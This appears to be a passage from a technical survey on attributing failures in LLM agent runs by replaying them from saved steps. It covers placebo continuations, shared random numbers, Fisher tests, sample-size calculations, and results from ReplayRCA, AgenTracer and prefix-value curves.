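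Parallel programs can also affect each other through shared random numbers. The standard version of the benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp used runs several tasks in parallel and uses a single stream of random numbers to determine tool failures for all of them. If one task makes an extra call, it takes a number that another task would have received.

An unannounced update to a hosted model is a bigger problem than ordinary variation because running more continuations doesn't average it out. If an engineer runs all the uncorrected continuations on Monday and all the corrected ones on Thursday, the effects of an update on Wednesday will look like effects of the correction. Alternating between the two during the same period reduces this risk, along with the risk from changes in websites and server load.

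### How much this changes whole runs

Luan and colleagues measured the combined effect on agent teams that had failed at web tasks. All the agents used the hosted model deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0. The researchers restarted the whole task three times for each of the 536 failures. They also replayed each failed run three times from the labelled step, without correcting anything.

| | Full rerun | Replay from the restored prefix |
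|---|---|---|
| Same failure, share of all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

A language model judged whether two failures were the same by comparing their type, mechanism and place in the run. In a manual check of 72 judgments, five were wrong and three were unclear. In all five errors, the model had missed a failure that recurred, so the true recurrence rates are probably slightly higher.

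Replay reproduces the failure more often than a full rerun because it leaves fewer steps that can vary. The difference was 10 percentage points when replay reused two or three recorded steps, 18 points with four to eight, and 26 points with nine or more.

About one replay in five did not reproduce the original failure, even though nobody had corrected a step. Most of these replays probably failed in another way, since even three complete reruns produced a success for only 6.90% of the failures. An engineer who checks only whether the original error is gone could therefore mistake a new failure for a fix.

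The measurements do not separate the sources of variation, but individual cases show more than one. In one task, the team gave three different unsupported answers after the same restored prefix without calling a tool in between, so the difference must have come from the model or from the way the provider served it. In another task, described earlier, Wikipedia's data service rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

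Successful runs were even less stable. Luan and colleagues restarted each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

This does not mean that a typical success has a 52% chance of failing next time. The researchers selected these runs because they had succeeded once, and only about one run in ten in the whole collection succeeded, so some of the 54 were probably lucky attempts at tasks the agents usually fail. A single success after a correction may also be luck.

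### Giving both versions the same luck

If chance can't be removed, an engineer can try to give the corrected and uncorrected continuations the same random numbers. Simulation researchers call this common random numbers. It makes the comparison more precise because luck affects both continuations and partly cancels out.

Take the earlier version of the refund example in which the payment service is up 60% of the time. When it is up, the corrected report always leads to success and the original does so half the time, so the success rates are 0.6 and 0.3. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the corrected continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $Y_0$ be the same for the uncorrected one. The variance of their difference is

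$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_1-Y_0)=\operatorname{Var}(Y_1)+\operatorname{Var}(Y_0)-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_0)$$

With separate payment services, the two outcomes are independent, so their covariance is 0 and the variance of their difference is $0.24+0.21=0.45$. If both continuations get the same service status, they both succeed with probability $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. The covariance is then $0.3-0.6\times0.3=0.12$, and the variance of the difference falls to $0.45-0.24=0.21$. About 47 pairs with a shared service status give the same precision as 100 pairs with separate services.

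Giving both continuations the same seed works only if each random number affects the same event in both. Suppose a tool call fails whenever the next random number is below 0.20, and the numbers are 0.83, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.71. In the uncorrected continuation, the payment is the third call, so it fails. In the corrected continuation, the planning agent first looks up the delivery charge, so the payment is the fourth call and succeeds.

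The engineer can prevent this by assigning random numbers to events instead of to positions in the stream. For example, the first payment attempt could use the same number in both continuations, however many other calls come before it. Zhao and colleagues follow the same principle in their server, which assigns random numbers to each request and keeps them with it when it moves within the batch.

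The model's own sampling is harder to align. As with the Gumbel-max sampler described earlier, the shared random numbers apply to unrelated choices once the two texts diverge. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran the agent on the hosted model, 52 of 56 model calls came after the rerun had diverged from the original run, which left about one comparable call per run.

After that point, a shared seed brings little benefit, but it does not bias the comparison. Each version still succeeds at its usual rate, as long as every pair gets a different seed.

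A hosted model can be good enough for comparing success rates even if it never gives the same answer twice, as long as its version and temperature stay the same. Answering the counterfactual question about one particular run requires an exact match.

### One repeatable continuation is still one draw

A deterministic server makes a continuation repeatable, but repeating it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an engineer keeps the model's seed and all the tool results the same, then runs the uncorrected and corrected continuations ten times each. The uncorrected one fails every time and the corrected one succeeds every time. Each group contains the same continuation ten times, so the twenty runs provide only as much evidence as one run of each.

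The original version can easily fail and the corrected version succeed on the same seed by chance. If the correction had no effect and each version succeeded independently 30% of the time, this would happen on a randomly chosen seed with probability $0.7\times0.3=0.21$.

Replaying at temperature 0 can also misrepresent how the agent behaves in use. In the example at the start of this section, the agent checks the policy 30% of the time at temperature 1 but never at temperature 0. If the shop uses temperature 1, a replay at temperature 0 misses all the runs where the agent recovers on its own.

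It is better to keep the original run's temperature and use a new seed for each pair of continuations. SGLang recommends different seeds to get varied but reproducible answers. The engineer can then measure how often each version succeeds and rerun any surprising continuation exactly.

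## Comparing corrected runs with uncorrected ones

One successful continuation after a correction doesn't show that the correction caused the success. In the failed refund run, 30% of continuations succeed even with the wrong report at step 5, so one that succeeds after an engineer corrects the report might have succeeded anyway.

When most corrections do nothing, most flips are false alarms. Suppose an engineer tries 100 corrections on runs like this one, and 10 of them raise the success rate from 30% to 60% while the other 90 have no effect. With one continuation each, about 6 of the useful corrections and 27 of the useless ones produce a flip, so about 18% of the flips come from a correction that works. The engineer would also discard the roughly 4 useful corrections whose only continuation failed.

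### Placebo continuations

The remedy is to run several continuations with the correction and several with the original step unchanged, then compare their success rates. The uncorrected ones are called placebo continuations, after the dummy pills in drug trials. A success in a placebo continuation is called spontaneous recovery, because the agent succeeded without the correction.

Canale and Soulis score every correction in ReplayRCA this way. Let $a_t$ be the agent's original action at step $t$ and $a'$ the action that replaces it. $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. With $k$ continuations in each group, the score is

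$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

They call this difference causal repair and give it in percentage points. In the refund run, the correct report would score 60 − 30 = 30 points if the engineer ran enough continuations.

Corrected and uncorrected runs are restored in the same way, so if restarting the agent changes its chances of success, the effect applies to both groups and cancels out. For example, the payment service may be more reliable today than it was during the original run. If we compared the corrected runs with the recorded failure instead, we would attribute any such change to the correction, along with every recovery that would have happened without it.

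Shah's basic test compares reruns with the recorded run, so it counts the 36% success rate from redrawing step 5 as a 36-point effect, although 30 of those points are spontaneous recovery. Shah's method does include the placebo control that this comparison lacks, because redrawing step 6 keeps the wrong report from step 5 and lets everything after it vary.

The placebo has to start at the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery changes over the run. In ReplayRCA, placebo continuations succeeded 19% of the time when they started in the first quarter of the run, and between 2% and 9% in the other three quarters. They never succeeded when they started at the last step, because repeating the final action reproduces the failed result.

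### When the correction adds text

Leaving the original step in place is a good control if the correction replaces one action with another. If the correction adds a note to the agent's history, the control run should also get a note, but one without the corrective information. Otherwise the engineer can't tell whether the agent used the information or just became more careful because someone interrupted it.

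*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) uses such a control. The experiment restores 319 states in which an earlier error has already damaged the environment, and two different models continue from each. One group of continuations receives a truthful note about the error and another a neutral note of the same length, so the difference between their results is the effect of the note's content. Two further groups continue from either the original history or one rewritten to hide the error. The experiment can therefore test whether telling the agent about a mistake works better than hiding it from the history.

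The choice of placebo can change the conclusion. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. They gave the agent an outdated description of its surroundings, let it take four more actions, then copied the run and had the agent look around again in the copy. On 65 tasks, looking again raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points compared with continuing without looking.

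In another version, the agent looked around but did not see the result. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full version had rescued. Seeing the result added only 3.1 points over this control (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 10.8). Most of the benefit therefore did not require the new information. Asking the agent to make a new plan without looking around helped much less, so interruption alone does not explain the benefit.

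### The ReplayRCA results

ReplayRCA contains 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Each of 13 models read the full log of every run, knowing that it had failed but not why. For each run, the model then chose one step and one replacement action. The original agent continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

For comparison, Canale and Soulis also picked steps at random and replayed them unchanged. The table shows this baseline and some of the models.

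| Diagnosing model | Success after the correction | Gain over placebo, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 40 to 63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 35 to 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | +42.9 | 33 to 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 32 to 54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | +37.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | 26 to 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 22 to 43 |
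| Random step, unchanged | 27.7% | −0.6 | −2 to 0 |

In the last row, replaying a random step without changing anything still led to success 27.7% of the time, so the raw success rate can be misleading. The gain over placebo is close to zero, as it should be when both groups contain the same action.

The amount to subtract differs by model, so 27.7% does not apply to all of them. Subtracting the placebo result lowered Grok 4.7's success rate by only 4.5 points but GPT-6 Luna's by 11.6, because GPT-6 Luna chose steps from which the agent recovered more often without help. GPT-6 Luna has a higher raw success rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but a lower one after the subtraction. Random steps probably have a higher recovery rate than the steps the models chose because many of them come before the agent's mistake, which gives the agent another chance to avoid it.

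All 13 models proposed corrections that clearly helped on average, but the study can't establish which model is best. With 78 possible pairs of models, some would differ noticeably by chance alone, and after a standard adjustment for this many comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant. When Canale and Soulis split the runs into random halves and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47.

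The results also depend on the models' settings. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort because they otherwise used up their output limit before answering. With a larger limit and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

Five of the 62 runs failed in every continuation, whichever model proposed the correction. Some of these runs may contain several independent mistakes, which no single action can repair.

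### What five continuations can show

An average over 62 runs is much more reliable than the result for one run. The 44-step run described earlier, in which the agent sent a customer an incomplete email, shows the difference. The table lists all 13 proposed corrections, with a p-value calculated from the published counts.

| Correction | Models | Corrected | Placebo | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
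| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 7 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0.024 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0.10 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0.083 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0.50 |
| Raise a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0/5 | 3/5 | 0.083 (for harm) |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. In the first row, six of the ten continuations succeeded. If the correction had no effect, those six successes could fall anywhere among the ten continuations, and there are 210 equally likely ways to distribute them. In five of these, all five corrected continuations succeed:

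$$p=\frac{\binom55\binom51}{\binom{10}{6}}=\frac{5}{210}\approx0.024$$

By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first row counts as evidence that the correction worked. With five continuations per group, the groups must differ by at least four successes to meet that threshold. A useless correction can easily produce a result of 3/5 against 0/5, even though that result looks convincing.

The last row also shows why a method should be able to detect harm. Counting only flips would show that raising the refund did not help. Comparing it with the placebo suggests that the correction may have ruined a run that was about to recover, although the evidence for this is no stronger than it is for looking up an order.

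The nine rewritten emails share the same five placebo continuations. If those five failed unusually often by chance, all nine scores are too high. An engineer who treats the nine emails as versions of the same correction can pool them. The corrected group then has 43 successes in 45 continuations, against 1 in 5 for the placebo, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. This is strong evidence that a better email at step 43 would have helped, even though the evidence for each individual email is weak.

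### How many continuations to run

The required number depends on the success rates and on how much risk of error the engineer accepts. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. The second figure is the test's power. For success rates $p_0$ without the correction and $p_1$ with it, and their average $\bar p$, the approximate number per group is

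$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%, for a two-sided test that could also detect harm. For a rise from 20% to 50%, this gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.675+0.84\times0.640)^2}{0.3^2}\approx38.5$$

so the engineer needs about 39 continuations per group, or 78 in total. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 45 per group.

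| Success without correction | Success with correction | Continuations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10 |
| 20% | 50% | 39 |
| 30% | 60% (the refund run) | 42 |
| 20% | 30% | 294 |

With only five continuations per group, a one-sided Fisher test would detect the rise from 20% to 50% about 7% of the time. A non-significant result from such a small test is therefore almost no evidence about whether the step mattered.

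The engineer should choose in advance how many continuations to run, because stopping as soon as the corrected group looks better produces too many false alarms. It also helps to report a range for the size of the effect. If 24 of 40 corrected continuations of the refund run succeed, compared with 12 of 40 placebo continuations, the estimated gain is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 51.

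A study that compares diagnosing models can use fewer continuations per run because it averages over many runs. When Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores with one continuation per group instead of five, a model's score changed by only 3.2 points on average. Adding more failed runs would help them more than adding continuations. They estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 84 runs, and a 5-point difference about 337.

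In some environments, a single continuation per group is often enough even for one state. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compares intervening in an agent's run with letting the agent continue, using 72 saved states from each of two text-based games. One run of each option led to the same choice as the average of five runs in 69 states of the first game and 66 of the second. Most disagreements occurred where the two options were almost equally good. An engineer can check whether a system is this predictable by running a few placebo continuations first. If they nearly all end the same way, a large effect will show up quickly.

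When an engineer tests many steps, chance is likely to have inflated the largest measured effect. Shen and colleagues saw this when looking for the step at which a coding agent's probability of success fell the most. They first ran eight continuations from each of many points, then increased the number to 32 at the points on either side of the largest fall they could narrow down to one step. In 34 of 47 failed runs, that fall shrank so much that another, which they had not retested, became the largest. An engineer who picks the step with the largest effect should therefore measure that effect again with new continuations.

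### Counting any success as proof

As noted earlier, Bonagiri and colleagues' CausalFlow counts a step as a cause if any of three corrections succeeds, which lets luck inflate the score. It has no control group with the original step. At the 27.7% recovery rate from ReplayRCA's random steps, the chance that a useless change passes this test is

$$1-(1-0.277)^3\approx0.62$$

With five attempts, the chance rises to 80%.

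The 62% applies to a run that recovers 27.7% of the time. In ReplayRCA, 27.7% is an average over different runs and steps. If some of them always recovered and the others never did, three attempts would give the same result as one, and only 27.7% of useless changes would pass. The real figure for the runs and steps in ReplayRCA lies between 27.7% and 62%. The rule is safe only when continuations with the original step always fail, and an engineer needs placebo continuations to know whether they do.

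Allowing several attempts can also hide a real difference. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer, resuming its failed tasks either from the beginning or from a later point, such as the step before its first error. A task counted as solved if any of up to five continuations succeeded. Resuming from a later point worked better, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, because repeated restarts from the beginning also gave the agent more chances to succeed.

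The same happens in the refund run. A single attempt succeeds 30% of the time with the wrong report and 60% with the correct one, a gain of 30 points. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 83% with the wrong report and 99% with the correct one, a gain of only 16 points.

### Rescues and harms

A difference between success rates is a net figure, so it doesn't show how often an intervention does damage. Xiao and colleagues counted the tasks that changed in each direction. When their agent had received an outdated observation, immediately looking around again rescued 17 of 106 tasks and ruined 10 that would otherwise have succeeded, for a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. When the observation had been correct, looking again rescued two tasks and ruined six.

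To count rescues and harms, you need to know how the same run would have ended with and without the correction. Xiao and colleagues always used the model's most likely next token, so they treated each outcome as fixed and ran each branch once. This setting doesn't guarantee identical output, so some of the changes they counted may be noise.

When an agent samples its output, a single pair of continuations is misleading. In the refund run, a correction with no effect would appear to rescue the run in 21% of pairs, as calculated earlier, and to harm it in another 21%.

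### Full reruns, random steps and targeted steps

Luan and colleagues compared six ways of repairing their 536 failed web tasks. Three restarted the whole task up to three times and stopped at the first success. The other three used SymTrace, the team's replay system, to restore the run to one step, add an instruction there, and let the agents continue once.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
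|---|---|---|
| General advice at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| General advice at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with general criticism | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with a request to reflect on the failed answer | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun without advice | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Specific advice at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15% |

The most successful method checks each step for four symptoms: a violated task requirement, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between the agent's plan and what happened. It uses fixed rules to detect these symptoms and a language model to confirm or reject each detection. At the first sufficiently suspicious step, it gives the agents an instruction that names the symptom and quotes the evidence.

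Corrected reruns repaired 108 failures with one attempt each, compared with 37 for up to three plain reruns. Only 14 failures were repaired by both methods. The other 23 succeeded only after a plain rerun, which included no information about what had gone wrong.

Some of those successes were not real repairs. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023. In the rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but admitted that they were relying on general weather patterns because they lacked the data. With the two methods that had the agents question the earlier answer, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, and the outcome check counted those runs as failures.

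The large gap between 3.73% and 20.15% could be explained by the targeted method choosing a better step or by it giving better advice. At a random step, the agents were only told to recheck the task requirements and correct any problem. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two influences. They could have done so simply by giving the same general advice at the suspicious steps.

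The random-step group is not a placebo because it received advice and resumed from different steps. The researchers did replay every failure without a correction, but they started from the step that human experts had labelled, and they measured whether the original failure recurred, not whether the task succeeded. It is therefore unknown how often runs resumed from the suspicious steps would succeed without a correction. The rate is probably well below 20%, because these agents rarely succeeded even with three complete reruns.

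ReplayRCA provides better evidence that the choice of step matters. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6.1 Sol diagnose all 62 failures again, this time requiring it to correct the last step but allowing any replacement action. Its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 points, a drop of 17.1 points (95% interval 6 to 28).

### Selecting failures that stay failures

A correction has little room to improve a run that usually recovers by itself. If placebo continuations succeed 80% of the time, even a perfect correction can add only 20 points. Canale and Soulis therefore selected stable failures before testing any diagnosing model, a procedure they call calibration:

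1. They collected 124 failures from 792 first attempts, leaving out technical errors and runs that reached the step limit.
2. The same agent tried each of these tasks twice more. They kept the 78 failures in which it had failed at least two of the three attempts.
3. They restored each run to its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and replayed that action unchanged five times. They kept the 62 failures in which at most one continuation succeeded.

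Of the original 124 failures, 62 remained, and the agents recovered in only 3.5% of the calibration replays of those runs. This figure is probably too low, because the same replays determined which runs to keep. Five replays are also too few to exclude all unstable runs. A run with a true recovery rate of 30% passes the last test 53% of the time, and one with a rate of 50% passes 19% of the time. So even calibrated failures need placebo continuations.

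Calibration makes the effects easier to measure, but it limits the conclusions, including the +51.3-point result, to failures that recur. The excluded failures were largely due to bad luck, and correcting a single step would have raised those runs' chances of success by less.

This restriction becomes more serious as agents improve. All 62 failures in ReplayRCA come from small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 first attempts, they found only three failures that recurred, and none passed calibration because the agent recovered in 60% to 80% of the replays. A benchmark built this way would exclude nearly all of such an agent's failures.

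Shen and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule to select their cases. They wanted to find where a run loses its chance of success, so each run had to have a reasonable chance at the start. They ran each of 150 programming tasks eight times and used failures only from tasks with two to six successes. Only 21 tasks qualified. Of the others, the agent solved 77 every time and 28 never. Their results describe tasks that the agent can do but sometimes fails, and don't cover the 28 it always failed.

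The share of failures that replay confirms also depends on the type of environment. Naagarajan and Streif's replay test confirmed 11.1% of failures in the customer-service runs described at the start, 7.6% for a coding agent, and 87.4% for telephone-company support. A team that tests only its stable failures should therefore report how many it excluded, and should not assume that another team's repair rate applies to its own system.

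## Searching a long run, and what it costs

ReplayRCA has a model name one suspect step, then tests the correction with ten continuations. An engineer without a suspect may have to test every step, which takes compute that grows with the square of the run's length. Skipping steps, leaving out the control group and using fewer continuations each reduce the compute but make the answer less reliable.

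### What it costs to test every step

The number of steps that the agents have to execute is

$$\text{steps tested}\times\text{continuations per group}\times\text{groups}\times\text{average remaining length}$$

A continuation from step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps executes $T-t+1$ steps, counting the step under test, if it ends where the original did. With $k$ continuations in each of $G$ groups, testing every step takes $GkT$ continuations, which together contain

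$$Gk\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=Gk\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\ \text{steps}$$

The failed runs in Canale and Soulis average 66 steps. Running five corrected and five placebo continuations from every step of such a run takes $2\times5\times66=660$ continuations. These contain 22,110 steps, equivalent to 335 complete runs. But five per group can detect only very large effects. Detecting a rise from 20% to 50% needs 39 per group, which takes 5,148 continuations, equivalent to 2,613 complete runs.

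Checkpoints remove only part of this work. Without them, the engineer may have to rebuild the environment for each continuation by repeating the earlier tool calls, a total of 21,450 in the example with 660 continuations. A snapshot before every step makes these repeats unnecessary, but the engineer still has to run the 22,110 new steps, each with a call to the model, and check the 660 outcomes. Shen and colleagues reduced the checking by testing identical program changes only once. The 1,200 runs at the start of their study produced 805 different changes.

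The model also processes the growing history again at every step, so a late step usually costs more than an early one. A snapshot of the environment doesn't reduce the cost of this reprocessing. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, cite an analysis in which text that the server had already processed and cached made up about 59.5% of the estimated cost of agent runs.

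### Scanning forward until a correction works

AgenTracer, the labelling system of Zhang and colleagues, uses one continuation per step and no placebo. It processes each failed run as follows:

1. Start at the first step.
2. Give a language model the whole run, any error messages and the correct solution. The model proposes a small correction that should not reveal the solution.
3. Replace the step and execute the rest of the run.
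4. If the run now succeeds, label this step and its agent as the cause and stop. Otherwise, go on to the next step.

Scanning a 66-step run from the first step onward takes at most 66 continuations, equivalent to about 34 complete runs. This order fits the definition of the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction leads to success. But the scan can stop at a harmless step if the agents recover by chance.

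In ReplayRCA, agents recovered from random steps 27.7% of the time. At that rate, the same calculation as for CausalFlow gives an 80% chance that the scan stops falsely within five inert steps. This probability is lower if some runs recover much more often than others.

In the refund run, steps 1 to 4 contain no mistake. Continuing from any of them gives the research agent another chance to report the right policy, and the run succeeds 36% of the time. The scan reaches step 5 only if all four of these replays fail, which has probability $0.64^4\approx0.17$. With the report corrected, the run then succeeds 60% of the time, so the scan labels step 5 in only about 10% of cases.

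An engineer can still scan with one try per step, then check each success by running more continuations from that step, both with and without the correction. If the corrected runs don't succeed more often than the uncorrected ones, the scan resumes. This removes most false stops, but it doesn't help when a good correction fails on its first try, which happens 40% of the time at step 5.

AgenTracer also creates failures from successful runs. It picks random steps, damages one at a time and executes the rest. If the run fails, it labels the damaged step as the cause. This label can also be wrong by chance, because a successful run may fail when repeated without any damage. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, about half the reruns of successful web tasks failed this way.

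The two methods together labelled more than 2,000 runs from six multi-agent systems, on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward depended on naming the right agent, and half on how close the model's chosen step was to the labelled one. The model received all of the second half for the exact step, 61% of it for a neighbouring step and 14% for a step two away.

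The trained model found the expert-labelled step in 37.3% of the short Who&When runs and 20.7% of the long ones, up from 5.6% and 3.5% before training. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. The replay labels therefore contained useful information, but these scores don't measure how many of those labels came from lucky recoveries.

### The last step at which redrawing helps

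Shah's search redraws each step in turn, without needing a corrected version, and attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still measurably changes the outcome.

The table applies this to the refund run, with the added assumption that the planning agent has a 2% chance of noticing the wrong amount at step 7.

| Redrawn from | What the agents can still change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
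| Steps 1 to 5 | The report, and whether the planning agent checks it | 36% |
| Step 6 | Whether the planning agent checks the report | 30% |
| Step 7 | Whether the planning agent notices the wrong amount | 2% |
| Steps 8 to 12 | Nothing that affects the amount | 0% |

Redrawing any of the first five steps produces a new report, so an engineer looking for the step with the highest success rate could not distinguish between those five.

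Shah counts an effect as measurable if the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. In a three-step model built so that the middle step decides the outcome, this rule identified the middle step.

The step the rule selects can depend on the number of continuations. With ten per step, the 2% success rate at step 7 would almost never count as measurable, and the rule would select step 6. With 1,000 per step, about 20 of those from step 7 would succeed, and the rule would select step 7, although the run had not changed. An engineer who uses the rule should decide in advance what chance of rescue is too small to matter.

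### Prefix values

Shen and colleagues turn the same kind of measurement into a curve. The prefix value $V_t$ is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues after the first $t$ recorded steps:

$$V_t=P(Y=1\mid\text{first }t\text{ steps},\;B-t\text{ steps left})$$

Here $B$ is the maximum number of steps allowed, which was 100 in their experiments. $V_0$ is the agent's usual success rate on the task. A failed run ends at $V_T=0$, so the curve has to fall somewhere. The drop at step $t$ is

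$$D_t=V_{t-1}-V_t$$

and the drops add up to $V_0$. In the refund run, the value stays at 36% through step 4, then falls by 6 points at step 5, 28 points at step 6 and 2 points at step 7.

The largest drop in prefix value is at step 6, but the decisive error under Zhang and Yin's definition is at step 5. The drop at a step measures how much worse that step is than what the same agent usually does in that situation. The research agent reports the wrong policy four times out of five, so the drop is small when it does so again, even though correcting the report would double the success rate from 30% to 60%. A mistake that the agent makes almost every time may therefore barely show on a prefix-value curve.

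Measuring the curve doesn't require writing any corrections. Each point needs only one group of continuations, because the continuations after step $t$ are the placebo continuations for that step.

### From coarse anchors to a single step

Shen and colleagues measured curves for 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using only runs whose recorded prefix they could reproduce. Their schedule starts with widely spaced points, called anchors, and adds continuations where the value seems to fall:

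1. **Screen.** Run eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the step before the end.
2. **Bisect.** Find up to three pairs of neighbouring anchors between which the success rate falls by at least 25 points. Run eight continuations from the midpoint, choose the half with the larger drop, and repeat until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
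3. **Confirm.** Increase the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop, and do the same for a second drop of at least 25 points.
4. **Certify the point of no return.** This is the earliest point after which the chance of success stays below 15%. Start at the first anchor with no successes and increase its number of continuations to 24. If the upper 95% confidence bound is below 15%, search backwards for an earlier point that also qualifies.

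If none of the 24 continuations succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 10%, so the point qualifies. If one succeeds, the bound is 19%, and the search moves to a later anchor.

Screening a 66-step run this way takes 104 continuations from 13 points, equivalent to about 56 complete runs. The full measurement averaged 331 continuations per failure: 111 for screening, 35 for bisection, 72 for confirmation, 58 for locating the point of no return, and 55 for testing steps that language models had labelled as mistakes.

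In one run with a clear result, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5, but in none of 32 from the end of step 6. At step 6, it decided that the cause lay in a different part of the program and searched for the corresponding file. The agent had committed to a wrong explanation, though the search itself did no damage.

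In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first change to the code. Four in five of these drops occurred while the agent was reading, only slightly more than reading's three-quarters share of all steps.

### How precisely the search locates the drop

To test the schedule, Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve as the truth, generated artificial outcomes from it, and repeated the search 20 times per run. The full schedule found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of these repetitions and came within three steps of it in 47%.

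Even with 32 continuations, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so drops of similar size are hard to rank. Exact matches were more common in runs with one dominant drop (39%) than in runs that lost their chance of success gradually (22%), which were the majority.

The point of no return is easier to establish because it requires only evidence that the remaining chance of success is small. All 47 runs had one, usually a few steps after the largest drop. But "no return" overstates what the test shows, since a chance of up to 15% can remain. In two runs, the certified point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. The agent had solved those tasks in two of eight earlier attempts, but those successes may have been luck.

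A late drop can also mean that the agent was running out of steps. When Shen and colleagues rescreened ten runs and gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the largest drop moved later in four of them. An engineer looking for a reasoning mistake should repeat at least the late measurements with extra steps.

### Judges' labels against the curves

Four language-model judges read the 47 failed runs and looked for the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers fell on the step or short interval with the largest drop. Another 26 reported no mistake, 67 fell before that step or interval, and 88 fell after it, including 43 after the point of no return.

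Some of these misses may be errors in the curves, because the largest drop is hard to locate. In a more direct test that doesn't depend on locating the drop, Shen and colleagues measured the success rate immediately before and after each labelled step, with at least 16 continuations on each side. The success rate did not fall at 66% of the labelled steps.

With so few continuations, noise can hide small drops. A real drop from 35% to 25% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. But large drops would be much harder to miss, and only 9 of 162 labels had a measured drop of 20 points or more.

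A human software engineer did not do clearly better. The engineer labelled 23 of 30 failed runs, and two of the labels fell on the largest drop. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong explanation in full. The fourth chose step 49, a test that passed.

These results show that the labels rarely mark steps where the agent's chance of success drops sharply. Shen and colleagues did not test any corrections, so the results don't show whether correcting the labelled steps would help. In the refund run, a judge who named step 5 would have picked a step where the chance of success fell by only 6 points, yet correcting that step raises it by 30. ReplayRCA tests corrections directly, and the models in that study often chose steps where a better action helped.

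### Restarting instead of repairing

A prefix value can also help decide when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the earliest step at which a fresh attempt limited to the remaining steps would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing.

| When to restart | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| At the restart point | 57% |
| At the largest drop | 56% |
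| At the point of no return | 53% |
| At a judge's label | 36% to 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% |

Restarting at a judge's label does worse than never restarting because some labels come too late and others interrupt runs that would have succeeded. The two newest judges each found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The comparison favors the curves, though, because Shen and colleagues measured them only for failures and so assumed that a rule based on prefix values would never interrupt a successful run.

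They also tested the restart point with real restarts, running eight fresh attempts for each of the 30 failures that had one. Of these attempts, 39% succeeded. The predicted rate was 45%, and continuing would have succeeded 26% of the time.

In 13 of the 30 cases, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing, so any predicted gain must be noise. The published counts confirm this, with a 26% success rate for fresh attempts and an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 cases, fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time and continuing 25%, so restarting does help when the agent has already gone wrong.

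Measuring a whole curve takes hundreds of attempts, so doing it to decide whether to restart one run would make no sense. A practical system would need to estimate the prefix value with little compute while the agent is working.

### Fewer anchors and judges' suspects

Shen and colleagues used the same simulation to compare cheaper searches. The 55 continuations that tested judges' labels are not part of these totals.

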